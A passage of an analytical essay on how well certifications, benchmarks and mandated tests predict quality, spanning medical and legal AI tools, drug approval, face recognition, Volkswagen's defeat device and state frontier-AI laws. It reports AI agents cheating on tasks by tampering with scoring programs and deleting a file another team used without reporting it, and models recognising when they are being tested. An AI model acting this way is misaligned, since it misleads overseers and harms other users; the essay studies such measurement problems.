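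A third benchmark, by researchers without such an obvious stake, offers mixed evidence. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ten systems on 1,536 items in Chinese. They scored each system by the share of available points it earned, and gave no points to any answer that contained a safety-critical error. The two medical systems came first and second, with Baichuan-M4 scoring 0.563 and OpenEvidence 0.449, but a general model, Kimi-K3, was almost level with OpenEvidence at 0.446.

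The rankings changed with the task. OpenEvidence came first on cases built from real laboratory reports, where the system had to work out the clinical problem, but seventh when the question stated the problem. Baichuan-M4, which ranked first overall, scored lowest of the ten at making recommendations on the laboratory cases. All ten systems answered at least 311 of 319 questions about medical guidelines correctly, so exam-style tests now barely distinguish between them. Zhao and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about medical systems as a class from only two of them. They also had to use OpenEvidence through its website, rather than under the conditions they set for the other models.

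Narrower comparisons are mixed as well. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most of the medical models it tested did no better than several general ones, though MedGemma, Google's medical model, often came second. Some of the medical models were older or smaller, so the result doesn't show that medical training is useless. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* found that MedGemma beat much larger general models on medical images. Its smallest version needed about one five-hundredth as much computation as the most compute-intensive model in the comparison. A clinic that wants cheap software to read images may therefore have good reason to look for a medical label.

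None of these tests measured whether patients did better. Ghassemi told Spichak that there isn't enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes. Rodman thinks that is the wrong standard for OpenEvidence and UpToDate, because he regards them as reference works, which nobody expects to affect outcomes by themselves. A hospital could reasonably accept that and still want to know how often the tools' answers are wrong.

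### Legal research tools

One test suggests that a legal label on an AI product may predict better citations but not greater accuracy. In October 2025, the benchmarking company Vals AI published a comparison of three specialised legal research tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and practising lawyers on about 200 questions of American law. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers 69%. ChatGPT matched the specialised tools on accuracy, at about 80%, but they scored about six points higher on the quality of the authorities they cited. The test did not include tools from the two largest legal publishers, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, so it provides little evidence about their performance.

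*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025), a randomised experiment from earlier that year, found a similar trade-off. In it, 127 law students did realistic legal tasks with Vincent AI, a legal tool that looks up sources, with OpenAI's general model o1-preview, or with no AI. Both tools made the students much more productive. o1-preview deepened their analysis more than Vincent AI did but introduced more invented material, while students using Vincent AI made up about as little as those without AI.

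The oldest and best-known test is *Hallucination-Free?*, which first appeared in 2024. Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale put more than 200 questions to legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, whose marketing had suggested that the tools avoided or eliminated invented citations. LexisNexis's tool gave false or unsupported answers 17% of the time and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw tool 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without access to a legal database. All of these systems are now out of date, but the results show that one product sold as "legal AI" can have about twice the error rate of another.

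In both law and medicine, the clearest advantage of specialised products is that they give better sources. That matters to a lawyer who must cite a real case or a doctor who wants to check a dose. The label gives buyers a reason to expect better sources, but it is poor evidence that the answers are more often right.

### Brands and Gray Swan's tracker

Brands might be more informative than labels, because a company that sells many products has more to lose from a bad one. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results that allow a rough check. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures, among other things, how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that Gray Swan asked to free up space in a shared store of files. The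 agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

Gray Swan put 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each one cheated.

| Model | Company | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
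| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Brand carries some information here, since the seven best-ranked models all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. But two Google models cheated in 8.0% and 62.8% of runs, a wider gap than between any two companies' best models in the table. A buyer who chose Anthropic over Google on reputation could also have ended up with Claude Opus 5, which cheated more often than Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

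Part of the gap within Google's range probably reflects age and price, as Flash is its cheaper line and 3.8 belongs to an earlier generation. A buyer could allow for that by treating the model's full name as the brand. However, an organisation often approves a supplier once, after reviewing its security and contract, and staff then use whichever of its models is cheap or new. An approval of "Google" would cover both the 8.0% model and the 62.8% one.

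The ranking also depends on the hazard. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. A company whose agents handle email from strangers might sensibly choose one of the Gemini 4 models despite their higher cheating rates.

The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5's figure is 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models mean little, but chance can't explain a difference of more than 50 points. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It keeps the test items secret so that developers can't train on them, which also makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

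### Web seals that attracted worse sites

Products with a credential can be worse than those without one. In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices. Benjamin Edelman compared sites with and without the seal in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), using data from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the TRUSTe sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. The sites with the seal were still more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy when he compared only commercial sites of similar complexity.

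Spence's condition for an informative signal is that it costs careless sellers more. Edelman's result adds that careless sellers must not also gain more from it. In an invented example, a certifier checks so little that its seal costs every site 50. A well-known shop would gain only 20 because customers already trust it, while an obscure, slightly shady shop would gain 100. Only the shady shop buys the seal, so careful visitors should avoid sites that display it.

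Stricter checks appear to make seals more reliable. Edelman found that sites with a competing privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau, which had somewhat tougher requirements, were better than average, though far fewer sites held it. In 2014, TRUSTe settled a US Federal Trade Commission complaint that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly rechecks it had promised between 2006 and 2013.

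Certificates in business software are less likely to attract worse sellers, because large customers insist on a SOC 2 report and so good and bad vendors both get one. The report may give buyers little information, but it doesn't mislead them. The risk is greater with new, optional badges for AI, which unknown developers need and famous ones don't.

### Hospital accreditation

Accrediting an American hospital involves much more checking than awarding a web seal. Inspectors from the Joint Commission, the largest accrediting body, visit hospitals and examine how they work. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2018) used the records of more than four million patients aged 65 or over to compare outcomes at 3,337 accredited hospitals with those at 1,063 hospitals that had chosen inspection by a state agency instead.

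| Outcome | Accredited | State inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' average rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Accredited hospitals did clearly better than state-inspected hospitals only on medical readmissions. The researchers did not count the difference in medical deaths as statistically significant. Patients rated the state-inspected hospitals slightly higher. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by its competitors.

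The study shows that the more prestigious credential added little to the cheaper one. It does not show that inspection is useless, because both groups were inspected. If the gap in medical deaths were real and accreditation caused it, accreditation would prevent four deaths per thousand patients, a large benefit for a process that hospitals can afford. The study can't establish that accreditation caused the gap, because hospitals chose which credential to seek.

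In September 2025 the Joint Commission published guidance on the responsible use of AI in healthcare with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, and planned to follow it with detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification. The guidance covers governance, privacy, data security, quality monitoring, safety event reporting, bias assessment and training. A certificate based on it would cover the hospital, not the AI products it uses. It could still be some evidence of performance if assessors asked to see the error rates that the hospital's monitoring had found. If they asked only whether the hospital had a monitoring policy, the 2018 results suggest that certification would make little difference to patients.

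### Certificates that went with better results

The most favourable evidence is for management-system standards. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies that adopted ISO 9001, a quality-management standard, with matched companies that did not. Adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. They also became more likely to report no injuries, although their total injury costs did not change. The study did not measure whether the companies' products improved, so higher sales could mean that customers received better goods, or only that large customers had started to require the certificate.

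The later paper *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) tested whether workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing safety at work, were safer, using confidential injury records from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries than others, and certification reduced injuries and illnesses by about a further fifth. An outsider could therefore have used the certificate to find safer workplaces, as the substitute view predicts. The researchers were academics using government records, so no certifier controlled the data.

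Certifiers' own figures are harder to interpret. HITRUST, whose certificate most of Ontario's approved scribe vendors lacked, reports that only 0.59% of its certified environments suffered a breach in 2024. It sells the certificate and depends on its customers to report breaches, and the number means little without the rate for similar organisations that lack one. The British government says that organisations with Cyber Essentials, its basic security scheme, make 92% fewer insurance claims. This figure involves a comparison, and the scheme checks specific defences against common attacks, so a real effect is plausible. But the government owns the scheme, and businesses careful enough to join would probably have made fewer claims anyway. As with the recall studies, such a link could help a buyer pick a secure supplier, but it would not show a government what a compulsory scheme would achieve.

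### When a credential should track quality

The certifiers behind the safety standard and the web seal differed in what they examined and how much. OHSAS 18001 auditors looked at how a workplace prevented injuries, the same outcome the researchers counted. By the same reasoning, an ISO 27001 certificate is more likely to predict a company's data breaches than its chatbot's accuracy. The nearest equivalent for AI accuracy would be a certificate whose auditors checked how a company finds and corrects wrong answers and reviewed a sample of the answers.

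Buyers can use pass rates as a quick check on certifiers. Suppose that half of a certifier's applicants are bad and it passes 98% of all applicants. Even if it passes every good one, it must pass 96% of the bad ones, so a certified applicant has at most a 51% chance of being good. A high pass rate is less worrying if bad vendors seldom apply because they expect to fail, as Spence's model would predict.

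Credentials also lose accuracy when a seller replaces the model behind a certified product. Based on the Gemini figures, replacing one Google model with another could multiply the rate of cheating by almost eight without changing the name on the contract. A certificate that names the model version, and lapses when the seller replaces it, would avoid the problem, but the seller would have to pay for more frequent tests.

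## Where gatekeepers do require measured performance, and how tests fail

Some gatekeepers refuse a product until somebody has tested it. The clearest case is new drug approval in the United States. Face recognition is a smaller case but closer to AI procurement, because a government laboratory tests the software and Virginia has used the scores to decide which programs its police may use. But buyers of fake bomb detectors skipped a test that would have cost them almost nothing.

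### How American drug law came to demand trials

Until 1938 an American company could sell a drug without testing it. In 1937 one company dissolved a useful anti-infective drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical related to antifreeze. It tested the mixture for taste and colour but not for safety, and reports of deaths followed. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 then made companies show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. If the FDA did not act on an application within 60 days, the drug could go on sale.

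FDA historian John Swann recounts in FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* that Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on drug prices in 1959. A former drug company executive complained of misleading advertising and said that some of the products didn't work. Kefauver introduced a bill in 1961, but drug companies, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed it.

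The thalidomide scandal saved the bill. Companies sold the sedative in more than 40 countries, partly as a remedy for morning sickness, and it caused 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects. Frances Kelsey had held up the American application since 1960, when she was a new medical officer at the FDA, because the evidence seemed to her more like testimonials than clinical research. The applicant complained to her superior, who backed her. In July 1962 Kefauver and his staff leaked the story to the *Washington Post*, and the bill became law that October.

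The thalidomide scandal had little to do with the law's main change, the rule on effectiveness. Thalidomide worked as a sedative but was unsafe, and Kelsey could already block it under the 1938 Act. The effectiveness rule came out of the hearings on prices and had been struggling for support since the year before. In this case, at least, the scandal supplied the votes for a testing requirement that already existed in draft.

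### What substantial evidence means

The *Drug Amendments of 1962* require the FDA to refuse a drug if there is "a lack of substantial evidence" that it will do what its label claims. The Act defines substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly and responsibly conclude that the drug has the claimed effect. Congress also ended automatic approval, which had let a company start selling a drug if the FDA ran out of time.

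The Act's definition does not mention randomisation or blinding. The FDA's interpretation added them later. Its regulations, which the agency summarises in FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), ask for five things:

- a suitable control, such as a group of patients who take a placebo
- a fair way of deciding who gets the drug, such as randomisation
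- measures against bias, such as blinding
- a well-defined and reliable measure of how patients respond
- an adequate statistical analysis

Together these separate the drug's effect from natural recovery, the placebo effect and bias from the hopes of the people recording results. The drug's maker normally runs and pays for the trials, but the FDA reviews the design and the data and can inspect the records.

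The new law also applied to drugs that the FDA had approved for safety alone between 1938 and 1962, so the FDA asked their makers for evidence that they worked. By 1984, reviewers had found about 2,225 of some 3,400 products effective for at least one use, according to figures in FDA Law Blog's *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*. About a third had not passed, although companies had sold them legally, some for decades. Some makers may have decided that an old drug wasn't worth a trial, so the share that didn't work was probably lower. Even so, the review is a rare measure of how many weak products can survive in a market that doesn't test for results.

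The FDA is now relaxing the standard. It long expected two successful trials, though Congress has allowed it to accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997. In February 2026 the FDA's leaders made one trial the default, and draft guidance followed in June. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests the FDA may now have to justify asking for a second trial. Al-Faruque's *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (2026) reports that former officials criticised how the agency developed and announced the policy. The campaign group Public Citizen objected that the FDA's leaders had cited no evidence for the surge in drug development they predicted.

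Under the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing a trial. Suppose 1,000 drugs reach their final trials, 100 of them work, and a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. After one trial, 90 working drugs and about 22 useless ones pass, so about a fifth of the drugs that pass are useless. After two trials, 81 working drugs pass and probably no more than one useless one. When confirmatory evidence, such as trials of the same drug in a related disease, replaces the second trial, it has to screen out most of the useless drugs that the second trial would have. According to the draft guidance, the usual threshold may be too lenient for a drug that seemed unlikely to work before the trial.

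The FDA clears most AI medical devices without requiring a clinical study, so its habits or expertise can't explain why it is strict about drugs. Drugs and devices fall under different laws, and their economics differ too. A patent gives a drug's maker years to earn back the cost of a trial, while a software company may replace its product before a trial ends.

### How NIST tests face recognition

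The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, runs a continuing test of face recognition software, long known as the Face Recognition Vendor Test. Any organisation in the world can enter free of charge, according to NIST's *Concept, Evaluation Plan and API*. The test works as follows:

1. A developer packages its software to fit an interface that NIST has specified, and submits it.
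2. NIST runs the software on photographs that developers have never had access to. It knows which photographs show the same person, so it can score every answer.
3. NIST publishes the scores under the developer's name, with a separate entry for each version.

The main collection in NIST's 2019 report held 26.6 million portrait photographs of 12.3 million people. NIST also used 3.2 million webcam images, 2.5 million press and amateur photographs and 200,000 side views. In its test of large database searches, NIST (2021) let each developer submit one algorithm every four months, which makes it hard to enter dozens of variants and have one score well by chance.

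Virginia wrote these scores into law in 2022, when it lifted a ban on police use of face recognition. Under the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology*, the state's purchasing office could approve only software that NIST had tested. The software had to recognise at least 98% of true matches on a relevant set of images and perform almost equally well across races, skin tones, ethnicities and genders. The office asks for more than this minimum, and Virginia Department of General Services' *Approved Facial Recognition Algorithms* (2025) requires 98% on at least five sets of images when the software compares two photographs, or three when it searches a database.

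The office approves specific versions of a company's software. Its list has entries such as "idemia-010" and "cogent-007", and police must confirm with the seller that they are running the tested version. This prevents a company from winning approval and then supplying whichever model is cheapest.

Sellers may have helped bring about the rule. Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned* cites a newspaper report that six lobbyists hired by the face recognition company Clearview AI helped drive the rewrite. Clearview's software is on the approved list. A company that expects to score well has good reason to support a testing requirement, especially if the alternative is a ban.

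Virginia is still weak evidence that buyers use test results, because it had so few buyers. In a state agency's survey, 151 of the 154 police departments with usable answers had not used face recognition in 2023 or 2024 (Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services, *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies*, 2025). The state police had the software but reported no use of it, and gave it up in March 2024. In 2022 their supplier's algorithms had updated automatically during routine maintenance, so an update could have replaced the tested version without anyone at the agency deciding to. The version of the law that contained the rule ran only until 1 July 2026.

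A 98% score can also be falsely reassuring. One of the measures behind Virginia's list is how often the right person comes first in a search when the software is set to return its best match, however weak. If the suspect isn't in the database, the software returns somebody else, and the score doesn't count that error. Virginia's law partly addressed this by requiring a second examiner and barring police from using a match to establish probable cause for an arrest. Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT* reports that some observers also think NIST's tests reflect laboratory conditions better than police work, where images are often poor.

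### Bomb detectors that could not detect bombs

Sniffex, the GT200 and the ADE 651 were hand-held devices with a swinging antenna that supposedly pointed towards explosives. Governments bought them based on brochures, training certificates and demonstrations. James McCormick, a British businessman, sold the ADE 651 to Iraq, whose security forces used it at checkpoints instead of physical searches. A British court jailed him for fraud in 2013.

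The demonstrations worked because the operator knew where the explosives were. A slight tilt of the wrist moves the antenna. People can make such movements without noticing, which psychologists call the ideomotor effect, so the operator need not be lying. One Sniffex demonstrator explained on film that explosives are easier to find when you already know where they are.

A double-blind test removes this help. Somebody hides the explosives at random, and neither the operator nor anyone in the room knows where. In *Effectiveness of the GT200 Molecular Detector*, Mochán and Ramírez-Solís (2013) describe such a test of the GT200, which Mexico's armed forces used. They hid more than 1,600 amphetamine pills and some ammunition in one of eight identical boxes, and certified operators searched for them 20 times. The operators chose the right box three times. Random guessing would do at least that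 well almost half the time.

The Sniffex explosives detector did no better than chance in a US Navy test that was easier than the seller's claims required, according to the extract in *Does Sniffex Work* (2007). Testers used 20 pounds of explosives or more, though the seller claimed that the device could detect a tenth of a pound. They kept the device within 25 feet of the explosives, against a claimed range of 300 feet. They also allowed the seller extra passes before having to answer.

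These tests needed few trials because the claims were so large. A detector that worked 80% of the time would have a 99% chance of finding the right box at least 12 times in 20, while a guesser would manage it less than once in a million attempts. The tests required a hall, some boxes and about a day of work. An army about to spend millions can't plausibly say that testing was too expensive, so relying on credentials can't be defended here as a sensible way to save money.

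Experience did not correct the mistake either. If one car in 10,000 carries a bomb, a detector that never reacts is right 99.99% of the time. When a bomb gets through, the seller can blame the operator's training. Customers can therefore buy such a device repeatedly without learning that it is useless.

Genuine detectors need the same precaution. FIU News' *New study reveals gaps in bomb sniffing dog training resources* reports that handlers of explosives-detection dogs often knew during training where the explosives were and could give the dogs unintentional cues. Yvinec's *Testing and Evaluating Results of Research in Mine Action* emphasises the importance of blind and double-blind tests for new mine-clearing tools.

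### What makes gatekeepers ask for results

The three cases differ in ways that could explain why two sets of gatekeepers required measurements and one did not.

| Possible condition | New drugs in the US | Face recognition in Virginia | ADE 651 in Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law requires the test | Yes | Yes, from 2022 | No |
| Testers can know the right answer | Only by comparing groups of patients | Yes | Yes, by hiding explosives |
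| An independent laboratory runs the test | No, but the FDA reviews the results | Yes | No |
| A scandal came first | Yes | Police use was already controversial | No, it came afterwards |
| Buyers purchase repeatedly | Yes | Hardly any buyers | Yes |

Iraq did not test its detectors, even though it bought them repeatedly and the right answers were known. An independent laboratory makes results easier to trust, but the FDA doesn't need one because it can refuse the drug and inspect the company's data. A legal mandate fits the three cases best, but three cases can't prove much, especially when they are well known because their outcomes were so striking.

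A mandate isn't always necessary. McLeod Health chose its AI scribe through a blinded comparison that no law required, and American hospitals report evaluating most of their predictive models on their own data. These organisations use the products themselves, so bad results hurt them. A law matters more when the approver is less affected by the results, or when no seller wants to pay for a test unless its rivals must too.

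The mandate also affects blame. Once a law sets a threshold of 98%, an official can defend a decision by pointing to the score, and has no defence for approving a system that falls below the threshold. The blame model predicts that officials will use test results when a score protects them as much as a certificate would, as it does here.

Like Ontario's list of scribes, Virginia's list is a credential for those who rely on it. But Virginia lists software based on its scores and, unlike Ontario's competition, sets a pass mark for accuracy.

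### Volkswagen and the predictable test

A seller can learn to beat a test that the law requires. Regulators measured cars' emissions in a laboratory, with the car on rollers and a driver following a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen wrote software for its diesel cars that detected this test from signs such as the wheels turning while the steering wheel stayed still. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

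Volkswagen's cars passed an emissions test that had known right answers, the force of law and accurate instruments. Its measurements were probably correct, but they didn't describe how the cars behaved in use. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University reported that emissions measured with portable instruments on ordinary roads were far higher than in the laboratory. American regulators made the deception public in 2015, and Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software used to cheat the test.

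Regulators had legitimate reasons to make the test predictable. When every car follows the same published procedure, the results are comparable, companies can't complain of unfair treatment, and the test is easier to defend in court. But Volkswagen could also use the fixed procedure to detect when a car was being tested. Regulators can reduce this risk by adding road tests with varied routes, as the European Union later did, though the results are less comparable.

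AI testers face a similar problem. In 2026, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute reported that recent models often reason that they may be in a test, which makes it harder to predict from test results how they will behave in real use.

### Picking the best score on an AI leaderboard

Sellers can also distort the results of a fair test by choosing which to publish. Chatbot Arena is a popular leaderboard based on votes from millions of users, who type a question, see answers from two unnamed AI models and choose the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that its operators let a small group of favoured companies, mainly Meta, Google and Amazon, test several models privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred.

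Picking the best of several scores exaggerates quality, because the top score is partly due to luck. In the paper's simulation, testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points. On the Arena's scale, a lead of that size corresponds to winning about 64% of votes against the lower-rated model. The researchers then entered private variants on the real leaderboard and found that even entering identical models repeatedly could raise the best score.

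The operators disputed the findings, replying that any developer could test unreleased models and that new votes after release would correct a score partly inflated by luck. Some arithmetic supports the second point. If a developer entered ten copies of one model and each received 3,000 votes, luck alone would put the best copy only about 10 points above the average. With 300 votes each, the gain would be about 30 points. Most of a 100-point gain must therefore come from real differences between variants.

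A company can fairly sell the best of its variants, but its ranking misleads buyers if it enters one model and sells another. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, came second on the leaderboard, while the version Meta released to the public ranked far lower. New votes couldn't have corrected the mismatch, because they would have gone to the experimental version.

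Voters' preferences may also differ from what a buyer needs. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that some models may have adapted to the formats and subjects popular on the leaderboard. A hospital that wants cautious answers learns little from knowing that voters liked a model's style.

### What blinding and hidden test sets can fix

Blinding and hidden test sets, which keep the test cases secret from developers, solve different problems.

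| How a test fails | Does blinding fix it? | Does a hidden test set fix it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges favour a brand, or operators know the answer | Yes | No | Scoring by a fixed rule |
| The developer trains its model on the test cases | No | Yes, while the cases stay secret | New cases for each round |
| The developer publishes only its best result | No | No | Registering every entry in advance and retesting the winner |
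| The product behaves differently during tests | No | Only if the test looks like ordinary use | Checks during normal use |
| The tested version is not the one on sale | No | No | Buying the product anonymously and testing that copy |
| The test measures the wrong thing | No | No | Trials of real outcomes |
| The tester earns money from the developers | No | No, and secrecy makes it harder to notice | Separate funding and repeat tests by outsiders |

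Blinding is an easy fix for one common kind of test failure. It would have been enough to expose the bomb detectors. It could not have caught Volkswagen, because the emissions were measured by instruments, whose readings don't depend on knowing the brand. Nor could it have helped Chatbot Arena, where users already voted without seeing the models' names.

Hidden test sets help prevent the cheating that public AI benchmarks allow. OpenEvidence complained that general models might have seen the questions they were scored on, a complaint that doesn't apply to NIST's hidden photographs. But outsiders have to trust whoever runs a hidden test. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* argues that private companies with hidden tests may have a conflict of interest, because some of them also sell services to the developers they rank. Their expert graders may also prefer models trained on the same company's data,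 because those models would share the graders' taste. NIST is easier to trust because it charges developers nothing and doesn't sell them training data.

Neither precaution makes a test larger, so ruling out rare failures still takes thousands of cases.

Publishing every test result is probably the easiest of the remaining remedies. Drug researchers already register trials before they start, so that a company can't run five and report only the one that succeeded. A leaderboard could list every private entry with its score, and a buyer could ask a seller how many versions it tested before choosing the one it advertises.

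Testing in normal use costs more, but it is the only remedy in the table that would have caught Volkswagen. For an AI scribe, a hospital could take a random sample of last month's notes and have clinicians check them against recordings made with patients' consent. The seller would not know which notes the hospital would choose, so the software could not treat those consultations differently.

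## What this predicts for AI safety certification

Hospitals and police forces can count an AI system's mistakes because it does a limited job and makes them fairly often. Counting is harder for the harms governments fear from frontier models, such as helping someone build a weapon or escaping their makers' control, because nobody wants to wait for enough cases. Lawmakers have so far mostly asked frontier developers for documents, and outsiders are only starting to check them. The three explanations should therefore make different predictions about the next few years.

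### Published frameworks in California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what it does to reduce that risk. Large developers are those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

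The law requires a company to write a framework and to keep the commitments in it, according to *Frontier AI regulations*, a guide by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes*. For the smallest company that the law covers, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

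However, the law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York yet has a clear mechanism for verifying that companies comply, so California would have to learn of a breach from a whistleblower, an incident or the press. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual independent audits, according to a LegiPlex summary. The final law omits them, possibly because of lobbying or doubts that there were enough competent auditors.

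Penalties for breaking a framework also give companies a reason to promise less. A company that commits to twelve weeks of testing for each new model breaks the law if it stops after ten, but it could hardly break the law if it had committed only to "appropriate testing". SOC 2 audits have the same weakness when a seller never commits to a level of accuracy.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York adds an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The office will evaluate developers' compliance and report its findings annually, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The law firm Davis Polk reports that the office and the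 state's attorney general will both enforce parts of the law.

Developers can't choose this assessor, which removes one reason for leniency. But the office could do its job just by reading reports, and it would need technical staff to test models or question a company's own tests. Neither state requires approval before a release, so neither can refuse a model the way the FDA can refuse a drug.

### Audits in Illinois

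Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year under SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits start on 1 January 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). The law covers auditors' access and the publication of results, but exempts some information from public records requests.

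Akerman describes the auditor's task as checking whether developers follow their stated protocols. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, such an audit mainly covers a company's process. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every test it promised without judging whether those tests would reveal a dangerous model.

The developer picks its own auditor, as plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there. The small number of clients makes this conflict of interest worse. If ten companies meet the threshold and five auditors share them equally, an auditor that loses one client loses half its work under the law. It might have other business, but it would have little chance of replacing that client with another frontier developer.

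Illinois could follow Gujarat by assigning auditors itself and repeating a sample of their checks. With ten audits a year, repeating two would give a 20% back-check rate. The state would need experts able to repeat the work, and developers would have to give a second team access to their secrets.

### Conformity assessment in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, and for general-purpose models. A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before it goes on sale. For most high-risk uses, the provider does this itself, by checking its quality management system and technical documents. Providers of certain biometric systems need a notified body to do the assessment unless they fully apply the relevant harmonised standards. AI in some already regulated products goes through those products' existing approval procedures,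 which may involve a notified body.

Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and providers to declare that level in the instructions. The declaration is therefore based on some measurement of the system, but the provider usually does the measuring, and the standards will largely determine how demanding the measurement is.

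These duties were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI in regulated products. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The standards were late, and companies did not want to prove compliance without them. Their reluctance fits the blame view, since a company could have tested its system without a standard but would have had nothing official to cite in its defence. It also fits the simpler explanation that companies could not tell what counted as appropriate accuracy.

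Providers of the most capable general-purpose models don't need a conformity assessment for the model itself. They must evaluate it, try to make it misbehave, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can run its own evaluation of a model and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw it. This power is stronger than any in the three state laws, but the Commission would use it on models already on the market.

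### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers have gone beyond what the laws require by letting evaluators work inside their offices. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto the team's conclusions.

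METR's earlier terms were weaker. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report. The company could veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four evaluators. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The research lab Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside the models.

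Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment beyond computing costs and facilities. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for more access, receives the report before release and can ask for redactions. Transluce may say publicly whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted report. OpenAI's rules for the four evaluators also include disclosure periods that can delay publication.

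Transluce will test at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but the most important restriction bars it from publishing the results. Its public report will therefore leave out the models that outsiders know least about. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise from models in internal use, long before their release.

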